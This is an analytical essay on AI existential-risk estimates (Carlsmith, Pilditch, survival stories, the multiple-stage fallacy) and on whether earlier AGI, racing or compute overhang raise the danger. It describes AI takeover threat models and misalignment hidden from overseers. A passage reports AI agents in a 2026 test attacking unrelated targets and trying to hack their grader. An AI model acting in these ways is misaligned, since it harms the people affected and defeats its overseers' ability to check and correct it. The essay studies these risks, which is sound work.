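A simpler case shows why. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and a forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, the four possible combinations are equally likely and give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the average is 25%, the same as multiplying the average probability of each step (50% × 50%). Most of the risk comes from the one combination in which both steps are likely, and the median doesn't reflect how high the risk is in that case.

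### Pilditch's network model

In TD_Pilditch's model, the steps can share causes. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked propositions in which each proposition has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Pilditch borrowed its structure from criminal cases. To cause a catastrophe, an AGI needs a motive (a misaligned goal), the means (enough power) and an opportunity (a way around human control). Someone must also have built it, and the risk is much higher if people have an incentive to deploy it.

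Carlsmith gave a single 80% probability that the incentives to deploy would be strong. In the network, this probability stays at 80% if people can't see an AGI's dangerous features, but falls to 1% if they can see that it has misaligned goals and could escape control. Visible misalignment is therefore much less dangerous than hidden misalignment, because it makes people less willing to deploy the system.

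*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, the original 2022 post, gives these central estimates:

| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI is built | 31.55% | 58.12% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it is built | 5.32% | 11.22% |
| Overall risk of catastrophe | 1.68% | 6.53% |

In each column, the third number is the product of the first two, apart from rounding. The post's summary describes both 5.32% and 11.22% as assuming AGI by 2070, but the second fits the overall total only if it assumes AGI by 2100, so the two figures are weaker evidence of a delay between AGI and catastrophe than they first appear. The risk also rises because the model assumes that, over time, AI becomes harder to understand and the world more vulnerable to it.

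The model's results are low because it assumes a 65% chance that the hardware for AGI will be affordable by 2070 and a 65% chance that someone will have a workable design by then, and treats the two as independent. That makes the chance of having both 42%, whereas Carlsmith used 65% for his whole first premise.

The model also gives only a 20% chance that, by 2070, an AGI would be working within systems that let it cause an existential catastrophe, so its estimate of the risk given AGI can't go much above 20% in that year, however likely misalignment is. Pilditch, an expert in modeling rather than AI, recommended more research on this number and described some of the model's other inputs as placeholders. A later version of the post notes that the chance of building AGI has probably risen since October 2022, and keeps only the estimates of risk given AGI.

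### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues analyze P(doom) through four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. If neither happens, alignment may give powerful AI systems goals that keep them from destroying humanity. If alignment fails too, people may be able to detect and disable the dangerous systems through oversight.

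Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To estimate P(doom), a forecaster gives each story a chance of success, supposing that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the chances of failure. The paper works through several imaginary forecasters:

| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
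| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan gives alignment a 50% chance of failing but has a P(doom) of 21.6%, because people might never build powerful AI, and oversight might prevent catastrophe even if alignment fails.

Cappelen and colleagues use the taxonomy to argue that P(doom) is at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity. To keep P(doom) below 5%, a forecaster must believe that alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time in the remaining futures. They consider this a strong claim, given the difficulties they raise for both alignment and oversight. An optimist could accept it or give the plateaus a higher chance, but would have to say which story they are relying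 on.

These estimates cover a few thousand years, so they aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. The long period matters most for oversight. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years, but only to about 7% between now and 2100. The paper considers the reply that AI could help make AI safer faster than it becomes dangerous, but argues that the balance would fluctuate and that, over a long enough time, a dangerous period would eventually be fatal. That argument is much weaker for estimates of the risk this century.

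### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that breaking an event into many stages can make almost anything look unlikely. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. That works out to an average of about 52% per stage, which sounds reasonable for any one of them, but Trump won the nomination.

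Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), says the most important mistake is failing to suppose that the earlier stages really happened. A Trump who had survived the first few stages would have been a stronger candidate than the one Silver pictured in August 2015, so Silver should have given him higher chances at the later stages.

The same mistake can lower an estimate of AI risk. In the earlier two-step example, suppose that both steps depend on one unknown fact, such as how easily AI systems can deceive people. It is equally likely that both steps have a 10% probability or that both have a 90% probability. The risk is then equally likely to be 1% or 81%, and the average is 41% instead of 25%. Multiplication still works if the second number is the probability of the second step given that the first has happened. That probability is 82%, because deception is probably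 easy if the first step has happened. A forecaster who left it at 50% would underestimate the risk by 16 percentage points.

Carlsmith's premises could be linked, because a world in which AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage is likely to have weak institutions or deceptive AI, and either would also make disempowerment more likely. He tried to allow for this in premise 5, but acknowledged that people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true.

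Links between the steps can also lower the risk. For example, a serious AI accident might persuade governments to ban further development. Cappelen and colleagues point out that successful safety work could raise the risk by preventing the accidents that would have led to a ban.

Another source of error is a reluctance to use high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that in late March, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. That corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then being nominated at the convention. People who have learned to distrust confident predictions may hesitate to say 90%, and in a long chain, understating each probability a little makes the final estimate much too low. Raising Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points each, and leaving the sixth unchanged,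 raises the result from 5.1% to 12%. Lowering them by ten points reduces it to 1.8%.

Carlsmith replies that some events really do require many things to happen, and that a direct guess at P(doom) can hide those requirements. He also tried a version with three premises: a 65% chance that the systems are feasible, a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build, and a 20% chance that the dangerous ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is only weak evidence that the longer chain wasn't biased, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

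The same objection applies to the survival stories. The moderate optimist's P(doom) of 6.25% would fall to about 3% if someone thought of a fifth story and also gave it a 50% chance.

### When survival needs many successes

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that many things must go right for humanity to avoid an AI catastrophe. For example, someone may have to build an aligned AGI and then use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. If survival requires six successes, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of survival is about 26% and P(doom) is about 74%. Each added requirement for survival raises P(doom), whereas each added step in an argument for catastrophe lowers it.

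One reply is that people have rarely survived threats by meeting a fixed list of conditions. The Cold War powers avoided nuclear war without making the world permanently safe from it, and humanity might survive AI in the same way. Soares answers that AI is different because many groups are trying to build AGI and a mistake by any one of them could be fatal.

The probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%, so if the two framings imply different risks, at least one is wrong. Carlsmith checked his estimate by restating his premises as ways to avoid catastrophe, and got about a 95% chance of survival. When someone's two lists disagree, which to trust depends largely on whether one misaligned AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If it would, every developer has to avoid building one, and Soares's kind of list fits better. If governments and other, well-aligned AI systems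 could contain it, several defenses would have to fail first, and the risk is closer to a product of probabilities like Carlsmith's.

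## The case that earlier AGI is more dangerous

A shorter timeline makes AGI more likely to arrive before a given deadline, and it may also raise P(doom) by making AGI itself more dangerous. Many people believe that AGI in 2030 would be riskier than AGI in 2045, even if both had the same number of years to do damage.

If AGI arrives earlier, alignment could be more likely to fail, or a failure could be more likely to end in catastrophe. People could also be less prepared for someone who misuses an obedient AGI.

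### Less time for alignment research

If AGI comes early, researchers will have done less work on alignment, so alignment failure is more likely. If the field is growing, halving the time before AGI cuts this work by more than half. For example, if the number of researchers doubles after five years, the second five years contain twice as much work as the first. AGI arriving after five years instead of ten would then cut the work done before AGI by two thirds.

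The last years before AGI may be the most useful for alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the date of AGI matters less than how long researchers have to study systems that come close to it.

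*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), also argues that the faster AI develops, the less progress researchers will have made on safety when they reach each level of capability. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each system, or to use it for safety research, before a more capable one arrives.

This argument holds only if safety research doesn't speed up as much as everything else. AI systems might do most of that research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith hopes they will, because human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow. But he points out that how much time those systems had would still matter.

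### McAleese's straight line

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese roughly estimated that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. On those assumptions, the risk is 42% if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and 32% if in 2040.

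The 50% is McAleese's guess between two extremes. He thought the risk might be 90% or higher with no alignment research. For the low end he used Toby Ord's 10%, which assumes that humanity works hard to reduce the danger. But the 10% is Ord's estimate of the risk this century, and the comparable figure is his 20% estimate of the risk given AGI.

McAleese considered three influences on the rate of progress. Researchers may solve the easiest problems first, which would slow progress. The field may grow, which would speed progress up, although each person might then achieve less. Research should also become more relevant as it becomes clearer which techniques the first superintelligence will use. He guessed that together these influences make progress roughly linear over time.

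McAleese added that even if progress is uneven, its average rate will be linear. Any curve has an average rate, but that doesn't tell us how much the risk falls in a particular decade. The table compares his line with two made-up curves that also start at 50%. The first assumes diminishing returns, so the risk halves every 15 years. The second assumes a growing field, so the risk falls slowly at first, then faster, and reaches zero in the same year as his line.

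| Superintelligence arrives in | Straight line | Diminishing returns | Growing field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 42% | 35% | 49% |
| 2040 | 32% | 22% | 44% |
| 2050 | 22% | 14% | 34% |
| 2072 | 0% | 5% | 0% |

If superintelligence arrives in 2030 instead of 2040, the risk is 10 percentage points higher under the straight-line assumption, 13 points higher with diminishing returns and 5 points higher with a growing field.

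The rate is even less certain than the shape. McAleese called his estimates very uncertain, but accepted errors of up to a factor of ten because he wanted to compare AI with threats such as asteroids, which are many thousands of times less likely to destroy humanity. An error that large is too big for comparing arrival dates. At a tenth of a percentage point a year, superintelligence in 2030 would be only one point more dangerous than in 2040. At ten points a year, the risk would fall from 50% to zero by 2027. The model shows what someone has to estimate, but it isn't evidence that the risk falls at any particular rate.

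### Slow laws and institutions

Earlier AGI also leaves less time to pass laws, negotiate treaties and build defenses. These measures mostly affect what happens after alignment fails, or when someone misuses an AGI that works as intended.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that progress in machine learning can't by itself keep AGI away from malicious users, or give the United States and China an agreement that removes the incentive for the loser of an AGI race to start a war. They accept that AI can help with political deliberation, but legislation, especially in democracies, and cultural change still take time. A race also encourages developers to keep secrets, which makes public debate harder.

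In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now do most of the coding at the big AI developers.

A very short timeline can rule out most political plans, such as spending ten years on a treaty, which would be reasonable for someone who expected superintelligence in 2045. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 without a slowdown. If the leading company doesn't solve alignment during the rapid progress he expects, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or a drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months. He complains that most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that are unlikely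 to pay off that soon.

The extra years would help much less if governments act only when AI is visibly dangerous, because a decade of harmless AI might then leave them no better prepared.

### Fewer chances to learn from warnings

Smaller incidents can reveal the danger before a catastrophe. Developers can fix the fault behind an incident, which makes later alignment failures less likely. Governments may also respond with precautions that stop a later failure from becoming a catastrophe.

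In 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody discovered until afterwards that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls a joint de facto message board in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He reports that many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details.

According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it was one of his two main reasons for calling for slower progress. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

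If that forecast is right, the incident gave people at most a year's warning. Slower progress would give people more time to respond to each incident, though it wouldn't necessarily produce more incidents, because AI would still pass through the same levels of capability.

### Competition

Developers who stop to test a system risk losing their lead, so competition makes alignment failure more likely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead can spend only three extra months on safety before a rival catches up.

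Even a large cut in a company's research effort may delay its progress only slightly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI companies. In its main example, a company that cuts the share of its resources devoted to research from 50% to 25% reaches the final level of capability after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the company's computing power keeps growing, which partly makes up for the lost effort.

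*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a danger to everyone doesn't make the competitors more careful. A catastrophe would hurt the winner and the losers alike, so the risk cancels out when each competitor decides whether to deploy now or later, and a worse catastrophe wouldn't give anyone more reason to wait.

Carlsmith gives an example in which the danger does affect the decision. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises it from 10% to 50%. Each country may therefore prefer to do whatever the other does, so a country that expects its rival to rush may rush too, which gives the rival a reason to do what was expected.

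In this example, rushing causes both the early arrival and the higher risk. A country that reached superintelligence just as early without rushing, perhaps through a lucky discovery, might have more time for testing.

### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. Supporters of racing believe AGI will give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept this assumption and argue that racing is still too dangerous.

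One of their reasons is that AGI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. They list takeover by a misaligned system, deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Solving alignment removes only the first. They also worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping a country find and destroy its enemy's weapons before the enemy could retaliate.

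Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of this research consists of testing whether a system is too dangerous to develop further or release, and the results are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much the winner would gain. AI may improve too gradually for a small lead to bring domination, and rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers.

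They illustrate the argument with payoffs for two countries, A and B. The numbers only rank the outcomes. The table gives A's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then after each correction.

| Outcome | Supporters' view | After counting the dangers | After also doubting the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
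| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns of payoffs, A does better by racing whatever B does. In the last column, A gains nothing by racing if B holds back, but still does better by racing if B races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice on these payoffs alone. It would be if a race were likely enough to end in extinction, because A might then prefer to let B win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race, and that A makes B more likely to race by racing itself. They didn't believe a race to AGI was under way in 2025, citing low government investment and a lack of evidence that China was racing. Their conclusion depends heavily on this reply, and they don't say what A should do if B is certain to race. If A can influence B through agreements or threats of sabotage, A's restraint could lower the risk and postpone AGI, but otherwise it might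 only change who builds AGI first.

### Short timelines and fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, people have less time to notice a misaligned system and shut it down, so alignment failure is more likely to end in catastrophe. If earlier AGI tends to take off faster, this is another reason to expect it to be more dangerous.

In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspected that pessimists about AI often let one general feeling of doom shape their answers to many separate questions. He listed nine, including how soon AGI will arrive, how fast the takeoff will be and how hard it is to govern AI research. He admitted that he had no good evidence that people's answers were correlated.

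In the most popular reply, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that timelines, takeoff speeds and P(doom) "really should be heavily correlated". He was surprised that people's views on them weren't more correlated already. He argued that short timelines give the world less time to prepare, and fast takeoffs give it less time to react and correct mistakes.

Kokotajlo argued that timelines and takeoff speed both depend on how hard AGI is to build. AGI will arrive soon and abruptly if training it takes only a little more than developers can already manage, but later and more gradually if it takes far more.

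But he also pointed out that a slow takeoff can shorten timelines, because AI systems that fall short of AGI are already good enough to speed up research, which brings AGI forward. Paul Christiano had made this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, in a section titled "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed the essay at length.

A slow takeoff can bring AGI forward even if earlier AGI tends to have a faster takeoff. Suppose AGI is either easy to build, arriving in 2030 with a one-year takeoff, or hard to build, arriving in 2050 with a five-year takeoff. In the hard case, early AI tools might speed up research enough for AGI to arrive in 2045 instead. The slow takeoff would then have shortened the timeline, but AGI in 2030 would still have the faster takeoff. Kokotajlo thought the difficulty of AGI was the stronger influence overall. He also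 recalled Christiano saying that AGI by 2030 would probably come with an extremely fast takeoff.

Another commenter, Richard Korzekwa, agreed that someone who expects AGI to arrive suddenly has reason to be pessimistic about timelines, takeoff and alignment together. But he didn't see why that person should also think that warning incidents will change nothing, or that governments can't coordinate. Kokotajlo largely agreed. Someone who expects people to ignore every warning has less reason to think that earlier AGI is more dangerous, because the extra warnings on a longer timeline wouldn't help.

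AI that automates AI research could make the last stage especially short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff that begins when AI fully automates software engineering. Research becomes 28 times faster because computing power grows and each model helps to build the next. Capability grows slowly for about a year, and half of the total progress comes in the last three months. Gan chose the hazard curve so that three quarters of the risk also falls in those months. The scenario isn't a forecast, but it shows how people could see modest progress for a year and then have only a few months to deal with most of the risk.

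Risk estimates may be higher for early AGI partly because an early date would be evidence that AGI was easy to build and that takeoff will be fast. Delaying AGI wouldn't make it harder to build. Someone can therefore think that the risk from AGI would be 20 percentage points higher in 2030 than in 2045 without believing that a delay from 2030 to 2045 would reduce the risk by all 20 points.

### Very high risk by default

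Some people think AGI would almost certainly be catastrophic if it arrived soon. In his 2023 essay *P(doom|AGI) is high*, Greg Colbourn puts the risk given AGI at about 90%. He argues that alignment has several major unsolved parts, and that a method that works on one or two leaves the rest unsolved. He also argues that alignment has to be essentially perfect, because any remaining flaw could be fatal once AI is far more capable than people. He concludes that "we need more time" and calls for a global moratorium on AGI.

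A commenter objected that Colbourn hadn't shown that a failure in any one part would lead to catastrophe if the others went well. The commenter also doubted that a competent research community would almost certainly fail if it had nearly 20 years and the technical problem was fairly easy. Colbourn replied that there might be only two years. His estimate therefore depends partly on his timeline, as it should if less time means more danger.

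More recent proposals also call for more time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that developers who worry about catastrophe face a collective action problem in which each keeps racing because the others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

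Later AGI is safer only if the risk given AGI falls over time, and a high risk doesn't by itself show that it will. If the risk were 90% in both 2030 and 2045, waiting would not make AGI safer. If it fell from 20% to 10%, waiting would halve the risk. Colbourn considers the possibility that alignment is impossible, in which case more time would help only if people used it to discover this and decided not to build AGI. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by Nick Bostrom that also separates the level of risk from its rate of decline. Even if the risk starts at 99%, the value of waiting depends on that rate.

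### Whether people would use the time well

One objection to all these arguments is that extra time doesn't reduce the danger by itself. Developers could use another year to make their systems more capable while governments do nothing.

The AI Futures Project puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% if takeoff goes at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan models the second case as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual pace. For both estimates to be right in his model, each month of that research has to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

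This rate follows from the two judgments, and nobody has measured it. In Gan's equations, if safety research is half as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75%, the same pause leaves a risk of about 57%. If the research achieves nothing, the risk rises slightly, to about 76%, because existing systems remain dangerous during the pause.

On the AI Futures Project's judgments, then, a year lowers the risk by 35 points, compared with one point on McAleese's line. Both figures are guesses, but they describe different kinds of year. McAleese's is an average year of research from 2022 onward, while Gan's is a year spent with AI that can already do all of a software engineer's work. Someone could believe both and conclude that the date of AGI matters much less than how much time people have at that late stage.

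In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the chance that building AI ends in disaster is not fixed and depends on choices such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Carlsmith would apply safety standards at every new level of capability, so that developers must do the safety work before moving on. A single pause followed by a race would not give them that incentive to do the work.

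## The case that an early date adds no danger, or reduces it

People who argue for waiting assume that the risk given AGI falls as the years pass. Some of the most pessimistic and most optimistic people in the debate reject that assumption. Others accept that extra years are useful, but think AGI would arrive more gradually if it came early, and that this would matter more than the lost years.

### Two flat lines

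In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to conflict with human survival once the system is powerful enough to act on them. On their view, another decade of the same methods would produce a more capable system with the same flaw.

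On this view the risk is about as high in 2045 as in 2030, unless developers change their methods. Suppose the risk is 95% with present methods and 30% with a new method that lets developers choose a system's goals. If there is a 5% chance that developers have switched by 2030 and a 15% chance that they have by 2045, the risk falls only from about 92% in 2030 to 85% in 2045. If governments halted development and researchers spent the time looking for the new method, the chance of a switch by 2045 might rise to 60%, which would lower the risk to 56%. Someone can therefore think the date hardly matters and still campaign for a halt.

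Optimists also expect the danger to be about the same whatever the date, but for a different reason. They think alignment is part of making a product that works. Few customers will pay for a system that ignores their instructions, so developers fix such faults as they find them, whatever the year. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave one reason to expect the work to be manageable: language models start out with a great deal of knowledge about human values and without goals of their own. If ordinary engineering is enough, AGI should be about as safe in 2030 as in 2045, though Leike didn't claim that the date is irrelevant.

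Someone who doubts that AI can have goals at all should also draw a low, flat line. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it was able to want things in the first place. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes his old arguments as the kind that come to mind first and have well-known replies. He found Yudkowsky and Soares's book better than he had expected, but he is still too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

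Current models pose a problem for both views that the risk is the same at any date. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical human, and would probably pick Claude. His judgment counts against the view that present methods produce alien goals, though Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their claim is about superintelligence. Hubinger himself remained very worried about future systems. The optimists rely on commercial pressure, which removes only the faults that somebody notices. A fault that appears only in rare situations, or that a system conceals, could survive years of ordinary engineering.

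Hubinger's post uses a graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, of how hard alignment might be, from trivial, through as hard as building a steam engine or landing on the Moon, to impossible. The flat lines belong at the two ends, and extra time helps most in between. Few people are certain how hard alignment is, so their estimates average over the scale. The numbers below are made up.

| If alignment turns out to need | Probability | Risk if AGI arrives in 2030 | Risk if AGI arrives in 2045 |
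|---|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary engineering | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| A large research effort | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Something present methods can't supply | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Overall | 100% | 49% | 37% |

Fifteen years cut the risk by 30 percentage points in the middle case but by only 12 overall. More than half of the 49% comes from the case where the date makes no difference.

### How a compute overhang forms

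The argument that an early date could be safer depends largely on compute overhang, the existing computing power that a new method could use at once.

Suppose that training the first AGI takes a million chips, and that the world's supply of chips doubles every two years. If researchers discover the method in 2030, when there are a million chips, the first AGI uses all of them. Its developer must then wait two years for factories to make another million chips before it can double the computing power behind the next system, and people can use that time to study the first one.

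Now suppose that researchers don't discover the method until 2038. By then there are 16 million chips. The developer can train the first AGI on a million of them and, within months, train a successor on all 16 million. If researchers had discovered the method in 2030, that sixteenfold increase would have taken eight years. There are also enough chips in 2038 for up to 16 groups to each train an AGI, whereas in 2030 there were enough for only one.

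The example assumes that chip production continues while AGI research stalls. If whatever delays the research also slows the factories, no reserve of chips builds up. The example also assumes that researchers find the method all at once. If they reach it through many small gains in efficiency, developers will use the growing supply of chips along the way.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. If companies move chips from research to other uses, they can move them back. If they cap the strength of the models they train but continue their research, they accumulate unused improvements in training methods, which a rival could steal. If they delay releasing a model, its abilities reach the public all at once.

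Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favor slowing down. They argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Suppose the last stage before AGI would normally take 12 months. Developers first pause for 12 months, and the methods they accumulate during the pause let them finish that stage in 6. AGI arrives 6 months later, and researchers have gained 12 months with today's models but lost 6 with more capable ones. The pause helps unless a month with the more capable models is worth more than two with today's.

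In the worst case, developers use the progress stored during the pause to jump straight to where they would have been without the pause. AGI then arrives no later, and the only effect is 12 months spent with today's models instead of more capable ones.

### Altman's argument in 2023

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the safest path combined short timelines with a slow takeoff. He thought that if AGI came soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate, and a smaller compute overhang would probably make takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to adapt to AI and to learn by experiment how to make it safe. The post adds that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

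Altman's argument for short timelines depends on a slow takeoff being much more likely if AGI comes early. A late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer than an early one, because people would have the same time during takeoff and more time before it. Critics replied that a company can choose to hurry but can't choose the speed of takeoff, which depends mostly on the technology.

The overhang also may not have been small in 2023. Developers were spending far less on training than they could have raised, so a breakthrough that year would have left plenty of room to scale up. A supporter of Altman could answer that turning money into computing power takes years, because someone has to build the data centers.

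The overhang argument for an early date has become weaker as companies have built large data centers. Within about a year of making the argument in a post, Altman was trying to raise money for a large expansion of chip production, and critics asked why someone worried about an overhang would want more chips. OpenAI's data center campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned to draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces.

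Whether those chips are an overhang depends on how AGI arrives. If it comes from scaling up present methods, developers are already using the chips and have little in reserve. If it comes from a new method that needs only a small fraction of them, developers could also give it the chips they now use to answer users' questions. They would have far more computing power for that method in late 2026 than they would have had in early 2023. Hurrying has not kept the potential overhang small, because the race to build AGI also drives spending on chips.

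### The jump in pretraining loss

OpenAI's training record is a partial test of whether hurrying keeps progress smooth. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the company's measurements and proposed using them to set limits that every developer would observe.

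The evaluation organization METR analyzed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line covers less than a year, so it is weak evidence of how long the new pace will last.

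Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suspects in *gw's Shortform* that this was an overhang. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips grew. It then solved the problem and used the accumulated improvements and chips all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't insist that the overhang account is true, but considers it the leading explanation.

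If gw is right, Altman was correct that overhangs make progress jump, but this overhang formed at his own company, during a race and without any pause, because of a technical obstacle. Short timelines don't prevent overhangs of that kind. The explanation also implies that progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the overhang.

Another possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up the research. The pace might then continue or increase, which would be worse for Altman's argument because AGI would come soon and takeoff would also be fast. Toby Ord has raised a third possibility, that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

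Overall progress has probably been smoother than the loss curve. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The pretraining loss doesn't measure the resulting gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index, and o3 scored 149. Models therefore improved a good deal in the years when the loss barely moved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models such as o3.

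Two broad capability indices, ECI and MCI, don't show the sharp break that appears in the loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the indices are the better guide, takeoff so far looks fast but fairly continuous, which is closer to what Altman hoped for.

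### Fewer and more careful developers

Altman also preferred short timelines because he expected them to make coordination easier. Supporters of his view argue that only a handful of companies can now build the most advanced systems, and that five companies can agree on a limit more easily than fifty. As chips get cheaper and methods more efficient, more groups will be able to build these systems.

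There is some evidence that a small group can cooperate. Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss data, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures. Agreeing on a shared measure is harder than it sounds, even for two companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per piece look lower. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily solve this with a shared test.

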